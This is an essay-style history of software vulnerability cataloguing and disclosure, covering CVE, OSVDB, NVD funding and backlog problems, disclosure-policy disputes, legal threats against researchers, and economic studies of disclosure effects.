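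NVD had meanwhile scored more than 13,000 old flaws automatically. It labelled these scores "approximate" because the CVE data held only about 80 per cent of what an exact score required. At the end of 2005 no software vendor was using CVSS for its own products. *Federal flaw database commits to grading system* (Lemos, 2005) reported that some vendors feared a lawsuit if they gave a flaw a low score and an attacker then used it to cause expensive damage. Because the CVE list did not include severity scores, people could dispute a score without disputing the list, and still agree on which flaw they were scoring.

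### How vendors came to assign the numbers

From the early years, MITRE gave some other organisations blocks of candidate numbers to hand out. It called these organisations CVE Numbering Authorities. Each had to be a large vendor with an established advisory service, or a neutral go-between such as CERT/CC. A vendor could then put a number in its first advisory without telling MITRE about the flaw beforehand, so one fewer organisation could leak it. Individuals could also reserve numbers, as the hacker known as Rain Forest Puppy did.

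These arrangements favoured coordinated disclosure. Authorities had to follow what MITRE called responsible disclosure. If the vendor was an authority, a finder had to get the number from the vendor. Martin and colleagues wrote that some conduct could damage the list, such as a finder refusing to work with a vendor, which often led to two numbers for one flaw. This concern was reasonable for people who maintained a list of names, but the rules meant that a supporter of full disclosure could not get a number on equal terms.

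MITRE still wrote nearly all the entries until 2016, by which time it had long backlogs. That October the CVE Program required authorities to publish their own records, meaning the full entries as well as the numbers, and began recruiting many more of them. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) shows how quickly the work moved:

| Year | Records published | Numbering authorities | Share of records from authorities other than those of last resort |
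|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6,457 | 24 | 0% |
| 2017 | 14,644 | 78 | 50% |
| 2020 | 18,364 | 144 | 58% |
| 2023 | 28,961 | 354 | 79% |
| 2024, to 30 September | 28,392 | 408 | 84% |

Authorities of last resort, chiefly MITRE, handle flaws that no other authority covers. They produced about 7,300 records in 2017, only slightly more than in 2016, so most of that year's increase came from the other authorities. The figure of 24 authorities for 2016 is doubtful, because the same report gives 45 elsewhere.

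Brian Martin, who writes as Jericho and spent ten years on the CVE board, thinks pressure from Congress drove the expansion. In March 2017 a House committee wrote to MITRE about gaps in the list. The new rules were already five months old, so the letter did not cause them, but it may have sped up the recruiting. In *400 CNAs, Yay?*, Jericho (2024) complains that MITRE passed its work to others without a cut in its funding and no longer reviews the descriptions they write.

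The change gave vendors most of the control over how the list describes their own products. If Halden becomes an authority, Ines must ask Halden for a number. Halden first decides whether she has found a vulnerability, then writes the description and chooses when to publish it. Halden can also supply the severity score, because the record can now include many of the details that Mann and Christey left out. By October 2024, 253 of the 411 authorities were providing CVSS scores, though few vendors had wanted to in 2005.

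Halden knows its own code better than a MITRE analyst who has only a Bugtraq post to go on. Reserving a number is also much faster. Lisa Olson of Microsoft, a CVE board member, says in the anniversary report that it used to take days or weeks and now takes seconds. But Halden also has a reason to call a serious flaw minor or say nothing about it. In CyberScoop's *Despite challenges, the CVE program is a public-private partnership*, Tom Pace, who runs the security company NetRise, said that "a lot of companies become CNAs now to hide vulnerabilities". Alec Summers of MITRE answered that finders can dispute a refusal and take it to a higher level.

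Neither of them gave figures, and hidden flaws are hard to count. Jericho found 55 organisations that had published no advisories when they became authorities, some of them with known flaws in their products. He updated his post in June 2025 with a count showing that 106 of 458 authorities had never assigned a number. Some of these may be concealing flaws, and others may have had none to report. Jericho suspects that MITRE recruited them to make the programme look successful.

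Under the programme's rules, which were revised in 2024 and also cover AI products, a vendor has the first right to assign a number, but only for a set time. If Halden delays, Ines can appeal to an authority above it, though she has to know the rules and be willing to argue. MITRE and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, are at the top of the hierarchy and can penalise authorities that break the rules. The US government funds MITRE, CISA and NVD, so vendors that assign their own numbers still depend on budget decisions in Washington, whatever country they are in.

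## Funding failures at CVE, OSVDB and the National Vulnerability Database

A catalogue of flaws could also get money from outside the US government. In August 2002, Symantec completed its purchase of SecurityFocus and its vulnerability database. That month, a group including the hackers H. D. Moore and Rain Forest Puppy announced in Las Vegas that it would build a free alternative. The Open Source Vulnerability Database, or OSVDB, opened to the public on 31 March 2004. Volunteers would write the entries, which would include details that CVE left out, such as how each flaw worked and how to repair it.

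### OSVDB and the companies that copied it

A new entry in OSVDB contained only a title and links to discussions of the flaw. Volunteers added a description and a solution when they had time, which the project called "mangling", and more experienced volunteers checked their work. If Ines had published her Postrider flaw in 2005, its entry might have gone months without a description, because nobody had to write one and few volunteers would have heard of Postrider.

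OSVDB's main contributors, including Jake Kouns and Brian Martin, ran it through a nonprofit, the Open Security Foundation, which could accept donations. Neither donations nor volunteers kept up with the number of new flaws. From January 2012, full-time staff at Risk Based Security, a company Kouns had co-founded, wrote the new entries. Anyone could still look up a flaw for free, but companies had to buy a licence to use the data commercially. By the end of 2013 the database held more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, far more than CVE.

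Some companies took the data anyway. In May 2014 OSVDB's maintainers complained on their blog that the security companies McAfee and S21sec had scraped the database, using a program to copy entries automatically. The maintainers closed the database on 5 April 2016 and said they would not revive it. They said several of them had struggled for more than ten years to make it work, at great personal expense, and that the industry had not wanted to contribute.

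Kouns and Martin worked for the company that sold the licences, so they were not neutral about unpaid copying. NIST's free database, NVD, also supplied severity scores and lists of affected products, so a company that refused to pay OSVDB could get much of what it needed there. But Risk Based Security kept selling a private database, VulnDB, and found customers. Companies would evidently pay for detailed information about flaws, but too few would pay for a version that everyone else could read. CERT/CC had avoided this problem by selling its members early warnings, which OSVDB could not do because it recorded flaws that were already public.

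### CVE's unstable contract

The Department of Homeland Security funded CVE, yet CVE ran into trouble at about the same time. By 2015, researchers who asked MITRE for a number often waited weeks or heard nothing. The journalist Steve Ragan reported in 2016 that more than 6,000 vulnerabilities disclosed the year before had no CVE number, about as many as CVE published in all of 2016. That March, Kurt Seifried of the software company Red Hat started a separate scheme to number flaws in open-source software. MITRE responded mainly by recruiting many more vendors to write their own entries.

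The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to MITRE in 2017 about gaps in the CVE list, and in August 2018 it attributed part of the problem to unstable funding. Documents from MITRE and the department showed that the contract's funding and schedule had fluctuated sharply. The committee recommended that CVE get its own line in the department's budget and a review every two years. Cutting a budget line would require an open decision by Congress or the department, whereas a contract can lapse because an official misses a date.

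### Two days in April 2025

In a letter to the CVE board that leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE vice president Yosry Barsoum warned that MITRE's contract to run CVE would expire the next day. He expected a break in service to harm national vulnerability databases, security products, response teams and critical infrastructure. MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the list would stay online but that nobody would add new entries after 16 April. Matt Tait, of the security company Corellium, said the list would then "rapidly fall out of date".

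That night CISA, which manages the contract for Homeland Security, extended it. The $57.8 million agreement was due to end on 16 April but included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, according to federal documents described in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025). The public learned of the extension on Wednesday morning. A spokesperson said CISA had used the option "last night" and the extension would last 11 months, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

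Before that announcement, a group of CVE board members had launched a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to take over the programme. They had planned it for a year because they thought a list used worldwide should not depend on one government. When KrebsOnSecurity added the news to its story at 11 a.m., the foundation's website was less than a day old and contained only the press release, which gave no source of funding. At 4.26 p.m., KrebsOnSecurity added a statement from MITRE that "incremental funding" would keep the programme running.

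If the spokesperson's timing was right, CISA made its decision before the foundation launched, so the launch did not cause it. Tuesday's uproar over the letter may have contributed to the decision.

In August 2025 Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told The Record that there had been "no funding issue, but rather a contract administration issue". The unused option in the contract and Barsoum's wording support his account, but MITRE's phrase "incremental funding" fits it less well. In April MITRE was also laying off 442 people after the Trump administration cancelled more than $28 million of its contracts, and CISA faced deep cuts of its own. Several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that this was not the first time CVE's budget had been in doubt until the last minute.

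Even if Butera's explanation is correct, it is not very reassuring, because it means the list could have stopped without anyone deciding to stop it. The vendors and other organisations that assign CVE numbers were still worried at the end of May, when the CVE Program (2025) listed stable funding among their top concerns and promised them a session for questions.

### What happened in March 2026

The extension ran out on 16 March 2026 without an interruption. MITRE and CISA had already renegotiated the contract. In January, members of the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that plans extended well beyond that month.

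Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, said that CVE had previously competed with other projects for whatever was left in CISA's budget, but that CISA now funded it first. The House committee had recommended something similar eight years earlier. Allor was describing the change as he understood it, and the other sources for it in CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) were anonymous. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said on the record that the programme was "fully funded". The CVE Foundation was meant to replace the existing arrangement, so Allor had little reason to praise it, but he now saw less need for a replacement.

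Neither the public nor the board has seen the contract's terms. One board member has asked for the contract at successive meetings, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A Freedom of Information Act request had also gone unanswered by March. The board therefore cannot check when the money runs out, what MITRE must deliver, or whether the new arrangement would survive a change of leadership at CISA.

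The secrecy matters more because the board has little formal power. MITRE has the final say over how the programme runs. CISA's plans for CVE, published in September 2025, described the board as advisory, and according to the board's minutes, a member asked for that wording to reflect the board's earlier role. Also in September, CISA argued that private control or "industry capture" of the list would erode trust, and offered itself as "a neutral steward". CISA sells no software, so it is probably neutral between vendors, but that does not help a foreign government that is worried about the United States.

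### The National Vulnerability Database falls behind

A school can't tell from a CVE number alone whether its mail server is at risk. NVD's analysts add a severity score and a standard code for each affected product and version. Scanners match those codes against the software on a network. If Ines's flaw has a number and a description but no code for Postrider 4.2, the school's scanner may miss it.

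In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work. It blamed the growing number of flaws and "a change in interagency support", but did not say how the help it received from another part of the government had changed. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that NVD had not analysed 93 per cent of the flaws it added between 12 February and 20 May, including about half of those that attackers were already using. VulnCheck benefits when NVD looks unreliable, but anyone could check its count because NVD marks which entries are waiting for analysis.

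NIST hired a contractor and expected to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024, but missed that date. By March 2025 its staff were working as fast as they had before the slowdown, but the number of new entries had risen by about a third in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. In April 2025 NIST stopped prioritising flaws with CVE numbers from before 2018, although attackers know that some organisations still run software that old.

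A larger cut followed in April 2026. NIST now prioritises flaws that CISA knows attackers are using, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in types of software that the government has defined as critical. Other flaws still appear in the database, but mostly without NIST's analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that assigned the CVE number has already supplied one. If Halden assigns the number for Ines's flaw and rates the flaw as minor, NVD users may see only Halden's rating.

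More money would have helped, but NIST also needed faster methods. It analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Funding for the NVD continued but did not grow with the work. CISA now runs its own service, Vulnrichment, which adds some of the missing information, so two agencies pay for overlapping analysis while many entries get none from NIST.

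### More than 67,000 new entries by mid-September

CVE published more than 67,000 entries between the start of 2026 and 18 September, or about 257 a day, up from 79 a day in 2023. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 for the whole of 2026. Microsoft alone fixed 1,411 flaws in its monthly update for October.

NIST says submissions to NVD increased by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025, which is probably too high. CVE published 18,364 records in 2020 and about 48,000 in 2025. The later total is 263 per cent of the earlier one, so the increase is 163 per cent.

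Experts told O'Flaherty (2026) that this volume was the main reason for CISA's latest reforms, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* attributes much of the volume to research with AI. Russel Van Tuyl, of the security company SpecterOps, told Mascellino that frontier models help researchers more quickly find and confirm ways to attack software. The totals do not show how many of the new flaws people found with AI. The list was growing quickly before these models existed, partly because MITRE had recruited hundreds of organisations to write entries. But submissions to NVD in the first three months of 2026 were a third higher than a year earlier, an acceleration that fits the experts' accounts.

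AI also makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw at nearly the same time. Suppose Ines and two companies' models all discover the missing check in Postrider in one week. If Ines and the companies each ask a different authority for a number, the list could end up with three names for one flaw, the problem Mann and Christey designed it to prevent. Somebody must then decide who gets the credit. In August 2026 the CVE Board discussed a pilot scheme for frontier AI researchers who assign numbers, and agreed to set up a small group to review duplicates, credit and each authority's remit. The board said the pilot would follow the existing rules.

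### A law for CVE, and CISA's reply

Two members of Congress, Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides, proposed to give CVE a basis in law through an amendment to the annual defence bill. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*, linked the plan to the "contracting fiasco" of 2025. Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to work at CISA, explained its terms in a post for his employer, runZero (2026):

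| | CVE in mid-2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | MITRE, with CISA as sponsor | CISA |
| Board | 21 members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Who chooses the board | The board itself | CISA's director appoints the rotating members; up to seven seats are permanent |
| Money | CISA pays year by year | Money from Congress stays available until CISA spends it |

At least five of the first rotating members would have to come from the present board. CISA's director could dismiss members only for specific reasons, such as neglect of duty. CISA and NIST would have to write a joint ten-year plan for CVE and NVD, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad.

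The amendment would keep money that Congress had already granted from lapsing at the end of the year, as most federal budgets do, but it would not oblige Congress to grant any. It would also settle who controls CVE, in favour of the agency whose handling of the contract had caused the alarm. Beardsley, who might lose his seat, saw "a lot to like" in it. He wanted a board with enough authority to make MITRE update its website and demand better records. But he feared that foreign governments would leave a list that was openly an arm of the US government, and that this would lead to several competing sets of numbers.

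The amendment did not get a vote when it first reached the House, because on 30 June 2026 members rejected the procedural rule for debating the whole defence bill. The House later passed its version of the bill by 216 to 212, according to The Record's *Extension of CISA 2015 info-sharing protections passes*. Even if that version includes the CVE amendment, negotiators would have to keep it in the final text, and the Senate's draft did not mention CVE when Beardsley wrote.

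According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*, CISA officials accepted in August that a law could strengthen the programme's foundation, but warned against rules that would limit its ability to adapt. CISA has an obvious interest in keeping its discretion, but MITRE could not have changed who wrote CVE records as quickly in 2016 if it had first needed an act of Congress. CVE board members had raised the same concern in January about earlier draft language from Congress, which, as far as they knew, nobody on the programme had helped to write. A narrower law could require CISA to fund the list and publish the contract, and leave the board's size and the records' format to the people who run the list.

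### The quality framework

In September 2026 CISA published a framework for what it called CVE's "Quality Era". It covers how the programme makes decisions, who takes part, how well the computer systems work and what the records contain. Possible measures include how long it takes to settle a conflict of interest, the number of active numbering authorities and how often published records need correcting. Mascellino noted that CISA set no targets or deadlines for any of them.

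Critics quoted in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) liked the plan's aims but doubted the plan itself. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, compared supporting the aims to supporting "the flag, motherhood and apple pie". He complained that the plan ignored the growing share of new CVE records with no machine-readable identifier for the software. NVD's analysts used to add these identifiers to nearly every record, but now add them to far fewer. Vendors could supply them when they write the record, since a vendor like Halden knows which versions of Postrider it has sold.

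Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already calculate many of its proposed measures but does not publish the results. Without today's figures, nobody will be able to tell in two years whether the records have improved. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype said he would believe in a quality era when he saw better data.

### European alternatives and the problem of who pays

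The scare of 2025 led Europeans to put more effort into their own systems. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, launched a European vulnerability database that gathers public information from many sources. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who heads Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL, and Alexander Jäger, an engineer at Google, introduced GCVE, a decentralised numbering scheme. Each participating organisation gets its own prefix and can issue numbers without asking a central office. The scheme reserves one prefix for existing CVE numbers, so users do not have to rename old flaws.

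A backup of this kind would have been useful on 16 April 2025 if CISA had not acted. VulnCheck had prepared more simply, by reserving blocks of CVE numbers that it could hand out if MITRE stopped. A permanent second system could give the same flaw two names. ENISA says it remains committed to CVE and takes part in it. However, an anonymous source told CSO Online that some Europeans do not want their data to refer to something the US government funds. Discussions have reportedly begun about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier instead.

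European money would make CVE's users less dependent on one office in Washington. That dependence was CVE's particular weakness, and AI safety groups with one large funder have the same weakness. Adding funders would help NVD less, unless they also paid more as the number of flaws rose. OSVDB did not depend on a single sponsor, but it could not get the companies that used its data to help pay for it. The CVE Foundation would face the same problem as OSVDB if it relied on voluntary contributions, although it would start with a list that governments and vendors already need.

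Compulsory fees would stop companies from using the list without paying, but could make it less complete. After the 2025 scare, one reader of KrebsOnSecurity suggested charging software companies for every CVE entry they create, so that those with more flaws would pay more. Halden would save money each time it told someone like Ines that she had not found a vulnerability. A fee based on a company's revenue would avoid that, but a government would have to make companies pay it.

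## The fight over rules for disclosure

CVE gave each flaw a common name, but it did not settle when a finder could publish the flaw. Vendors often said how long they thought a finder should wait only after the finder had published too soon for them. Rain Forest Puppy (2000) told Bugtraq in *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* that vendors kept complaining "we were never given a chance" or appealing to an unwritten standard of advance notice. The hacker therefore wrote down a standard, promised to follow it and invited others to copy it.

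The first version gave a vendor two days to make contact, followed by a five-day wait before publication. More than 400 suggestions came in, and the second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (Rain Forest Puppy, 2000), appeared that October. Rain Forest Puppy now allowed five working days for a first reply, counted by the finder's calendar, and then asked for an update at least every five working days. A vendor that kept in touch would get whatever time it reasonably needed to fix the flaw. Ines would have published if she had written to Halden on a Monday and heard nothing by the following Monday, but she might have waited for months if Halden had answered on the Thursday and written every week after that.

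The policy penalised silence, the most common grievance, but a company could still stall by sending a polite email once a week. Ines would have had to decide for herself when to stop accepting its excuses. CERT/CC's 45-day limit, announced the same month, applied however often the vendor replied. The two policies also differed over what to publish. CERT/CC never released exploits, whereas Rain Forest Puppy thought partial warnings were futile because other researchers would soon find the hole and might not follow any policy. Finders could expect credit and perhaps a free software licence, but Rain Forest Puppy's policy strongly discouraged asking for money, which could look like extortion.

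### "Information anarchy"

Microsoft wanted finders to accept firmer limits on what they published. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of its security response centre, published *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). He blamed five recent worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) on "information anarchy", by which he meant publishing step-by-step instructions for an attack without regard to who might use them. He wrote that the worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code.

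Culp also rejected the usual defences of publication. He argued that administrators need to know how to apply a fix but don't need to know how the flaw works, just as someone taking an aspirin doesn't need to know how to cause a headache. He also disputed that published exploits frighten users into protecting themselves. Vendors had released patches for the flaws behind these worms, sometimes a year before the worms appeared, but few people had installed them.

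Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Elias Levy replied on SecurityFocus that the cinema was on fire, and that Culp seemed to prefer an "information dictatorship". The Register (2001) disputed the aspirin argument. No single administrator can log in to every machine on a medium or large network, so trying the attack may be the only way to find the unprotected ones. In a message to Bugtraq, Levy acknowledged that detailed disclosure helped people who were attentive to security and, in the short term, hurt those who were not. He doubted that the first group would give up its advantage for the sake of the second.

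The identical code is good evidence that publication saved the worms' authors some work, but it doesn't show that they would have given up otherwise. Code Red is a weak example for Culp's argument because eEye had described that flaw without releasing an exploit.

Schneier (2001) gave the fullest answer, in *Crypto-Gram*, and conceded a good deal. He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute attack tools that anyone could use. He wanted finders to warn the vendor a few weeks before publishing, then publish on the date they had given. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, that nobody could easily fix. But he defended demonstration code, because vendors dismissed written descriptions as "theoretical" and because only a working attack could show whether a patch had fixed the flaw.

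By this point the two men disagreed mainly about what would make a vendor act. Culp asked finders for restraint but did not say how quickly Microsoft would fix the flaws they reported, and Schneier noticed the omission. In *Security woes* (Lemos, 2001), Culp said that Microsoft wanted "self-restraint" and did not want laws against posting exploits, but his essay had warned that vendors might have to find "other ways to protect their customers".

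### A draft standard and the vendors' guidelines

*Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* (Christey and Wysopal, 2002) proposed rules for both finders and vendors. Steve Christey and Chris Wysopal submitted the draft in February 2002 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Finders had reason to trust both men, because Christey edited the CVE list and Wysopal had belonged to the L0pht, under the name Weld Pond, before joining @stake.

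Under the draft, a vendor had to acknowledge a report within seven days. The pair had considered five business days, as in Rain Forest Puppy's policy, but decided against it because working weeks and holidays differ between countries. The vendor was to send weekly updates and try to fix the flaw within 30 days, or give specific reasons why it could not. If the vendor and the finder had a dispute, they were to bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. After releasing the fix, the vendor could ask the finder to withhold any details that made an attack easier to write for up to 30 more days.

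The draft was hard on vendors in some respects. It required them to accept reports from people who were not customers and to credit finders who followed the process, and it told them not to assume that a vague advisory would stop anyone from building an exploit. Many of the vendor's duties were written with "must", while nearly all of the finder's used "should" or "may". But vendors faced no penalty for ignoring a "must", while a finder who ignored a "should" could now be called irresponsible.

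Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian consultant who had found many flaws in Microsoft's products, made that objection. His *Responsibility RFC* likened the draft to Culp's essay and pointed out that the draft thanked Culp for his comments. *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water* (McWilliams, 2002) reported that Guninski feared vendors would use the standard to shift attention away from their "buggyware".

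Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft on 18 March, about a month after submitting it. Christey later explained in *it's all about timing* that the IETF's security advisers considered a document about procedures, rather than network protocols, outside the organisation's scope. That was the formal reason, but in his withdrawal message he also said he saw no way to reach consensus on the question, whatever the draft's merits.

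The work then passed to a group that did not need the finders' consent. Microsoft had announced a coalition on disclosure in November 2001, and in 2002 it joined Oracle, Symantec, @stake, Internet Security Systems and others in the Organization for Internet Safety. eWeek reported that the group's first draft, open for comment until 4 July 2003, was based on Christey and Wysopal's draft. According to Datamation, the group's draft introduced the idea that an arbitrator should make a binding decision when a finder and a vendor reached deadlock. The group released its final guidelines at the end of July 2003.

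| | Rain Forest Puppy's policy, October 2000 | Christey and Wysopal's draft, February 2002 | Organization for Internet Safety, July 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 5 working days | 7 days | 7 days |
| Progress reports | Every 5 working days | Every 7 days | Every 7 days |
| Time for a fix | No limit while the vendor cooperates | 30 days, or reasons for the delay | 30 days as a starting point for negotiation |
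| Details after the fix | Published in full with the fix | Held back up to 30 days if the vendor asks | Held back 30 days from the general public |
| Who settles a dispute | The finder | A coordinator | A coordinator, or an arbitrator |

The documents set similar deadlines, so deadlines cannot explain the dispute. They differ more over who decides what to do when talks fail. Rain Forest Puppy's policy left the final decision to the finder. Independent finders were not represented in the Organization for Internet Safety, whose members were vendors and security companies, many of which sold services to vendors. The organisation revised its guidelines in 2004 and then faded, and the guidelines had never bound finders outside it.

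Google later showed that a finder with enough money could impose a deadline. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team of salaried researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products and publish them after 90 days. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. A student who did the same might have faced a legal threat. Project Zero has since adopted a version of the grace period in Christey and Wysopal's draft. It usually holds back the details for 30 days if the vendor fixes the flaw in time.

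Their wider aim, a formal standard, was also eventually achieved at ISO, which does deal with procedures. Its *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2014) sets out how vendors should handle reports. The European Union has gone further by requiring companies that sell software and connected devices there to have a disclosure policy and enforce it by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The law requires Halden to have a policy, but lets Halden and Ines decide how long the embargo lasts.

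### Three legal threats

While people argued over disclosure rules, some companies turned to the courts. They relied mainly on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works or distributing tools that break them. The law was meant to stop piracy, but a description of how a lock fails can closely resemble a tool for breaking it.

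In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to break the technologies it hoped to use to prevent copying. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, succeeded, and a workshop accepted its paper for presentation in April 2001. On 9 April the Recording Industry Association of America warned Felten that publishing the paper could lead to legal action under the DMCA. The *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* (Oppenheim, 2001) also went to the workshop's organiser and to officials at Princeton, who had less reason than Felten to risk a lawsuit over the paper.

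The team withdrew the paper. In a statement read out at the workshop and included in *Reading Between the Lines*, Felten (2001) promised to keep fighting for the right to publish it. He and his colleagues then sued for a ruling that they could publish, with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. They presented the work at a USENIX conference in August without being sued, and a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed their case in November. According to EFF (2002), the government had told the court that scientists studying such technologies were not subject to the DMCA, and the record industry now said that Felten should publish. Felten decided not to appeal, though he would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling".

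He had won the right to publish his own paper, but the next researcher had only those assurances to rely on. According to Schneier, the cryptographer Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video in 2001 but kept the details to himself for fear of prosecution. Intel called the break theoretical, and buyers could not tell who was right. That autumn, the developers of Linux, a free operating system, also left security details out of a release, citing the same law.

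Hewlett-Packard threatened to use the DMCA over a flaw that had nothing to do with music. In July 2002 someone associated with SNOsoft, a small group of security researchers, posted an exploit to Bugtraq that let any user of the company's Tru64 Unix system gain administrator privileges. A Hewlett-Packard vice president wrote to SNOsoft that its members could face fines of up to $500,000 and five years in prison under the DMCA and the computer crime law of 1986. The letter reached the press, and within days the company announced that it would not use the DMCA to stifle research. It did not sue. The company had a real grievance because the exploit came out without a coordinated release, but copyright law was a strange way to pursue it.

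Michael Lynn's case ended less well for him. Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems and had discovered how to run his own code on Cisco routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that an attacker could at most crash them. Cisco had fixed the flaw he used in April 2005, and Lynn was due to explain the technique at the Black Hat conference in Las Vegas that July. His employer and Cisco then agreed to cancel the talk, and workers cut the pages about it out of the conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway.

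Both companies went to court the same day. The next day Lynn, represented by Jennifer Granick, accepted a permanent injunction that barred him from discussing the material again. The FBI also investigated, but nobody charged him, and within months he was working for Juniper, one of Cisco's competitors. The injunction prevented the person best able to explain the problem to defenders from doing so. Copies of his slides had meanwhile spread online, where anyone who wanted to attack a router could download them.

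None of these disputes went to trial, so none set a precedent that protected the next finder. They also reveal little about how many people gave in quietly, either after receiving a letter or, like Ferguson, without one.

### An exemption and a charging policy

Researchers later gained some legal protection, in stages. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt activities from the DMCA's ban on breaking digital locks. In 2015 Felten and other researchers obtained an exemption for good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices. Most of it took effect a year later. In 2018 the Librarian stopped limiting the exemption to listed devices, and later reviews have kept it. It covers a researcher's own work on a lawfully acquired product but not the distribution of tools for breaking locks, and supporters have to defend it again at every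 review.

The other main risk was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which has no exception for researchers. On 19 May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defined such research as testing, investigating or correcting a flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. Finding a flaw to extort money from the owner does not count.

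Ines is therefore less likely to face a federal charge for testing the long name on a stranger's server and reporting the result than she would have been in 1986. But the policy is an instruction to prosecutors and gives her no right she can enforce in court. A later administration could withdraw it, state prosecutors can ignore it, and it does not stop Halden from suing. Many companies now offer some of the missing protection through a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. Researchers who test AI models have weaker protection.

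### What economists measured

Supporters of full disclosure expected publishing vulnerabilities to speed up fixes, and Culp expected it to bring more attacks. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their co-authors tested both predictions at Carnegie Mellon University, which also housed CERT/CC.

In a 2010 study, Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to estimate how a vendor's chance of releasing a patch changed from day to day. Once a flaw became public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code secret. Vendors responded more slowly when someone other than CERT/CC published the flaw, which suggests that the source of the pressure also mattered.

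The figure measures how quickly vendors released patches, not whether the patches worked. It could also be too high, because finders may choose to publish when they know that a patch is nearly ready. Results were similar in a separate public data set, but finders chose their dates there too, so the same problem applies. Still, timing alone can't easily explain an effect this large, and the effect contradicts Ranum's view that shaming barely troubled careless vendors.

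One reason vendors cared about disclosure was its effect on their share price. Telang and Sunil Wattal found in 2007 that a software company lost about 0.6 per cent of its market value, on average, when a flaw in its product became public. The loss was greater if no patch was available.

Attacks were harder to measure. In 2006 Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar used records from honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to be attacked. Flaws that were both public and patched drew more attacks on average than secret flaws or public flaws without a patch. But patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while a patch that revealed a new flaw set off a spike, which then declined. That spike would be expected if attackers compare the old program with the new one, as they could with Halden's repair.

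Honeypots mostly attract intruders who try every address they can reach, so the study probably undercounts targeted attacks with secret exploits, the kind that most worried supporters of disclosure. It also can't count attacks on flaws that nobody ever identified.

In 2015, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham used a much larger source, the alerts a security company had collected from its clients' networks. They compared flaws published in full with flaws published through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, but did not change their total volume. Culp was right about the risk to people who install fixes slowly, but these results do not support his expectation of fewer attacks overall.

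None of these studies adds up the harm on both sides, so they cannot show that one policy is best. They do support giving the vendor a private warning with a deadline. Arora, Telang and Hao Xu reached that conclusion with a mathematical model published in 2008. In the model, a vendor usually takes longer over a patch than is good for society, because its customers suffer much of the harm from the delay. A body such as CERT/CC can correct this by setting a shorter deadline, and a longer one does not always produce a better patch. The right deadline depends on how likely someone else is to find the flaw in the meantime, which seemed fairly unlikely in the 2000s.

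### Nine hours

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of exploits and estimated that outsiders independently found about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records for browsers and other widely used software to put the share between 15 and 20 per cent. If discoveries are spread evenly over the year, even the 20 per cent rate implies only about a one in twenty chance of a second discovery during a 90-day embargo.

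A case from Linux in spring 2026 shows how quickly that can change. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026), a blog post written a week after the events, describes how Hyunwoo Kim saw that the repairs for a newly announced flaw, Copy Fail, were insufficient and shared a patch the same day. Linux developers often repair such flaws in public without mentioning security, and tell only a closed list of engineers what the change is for. They rely on readers missing one repair among thousands. Nine hours after Kim reported the flaw, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported it too.

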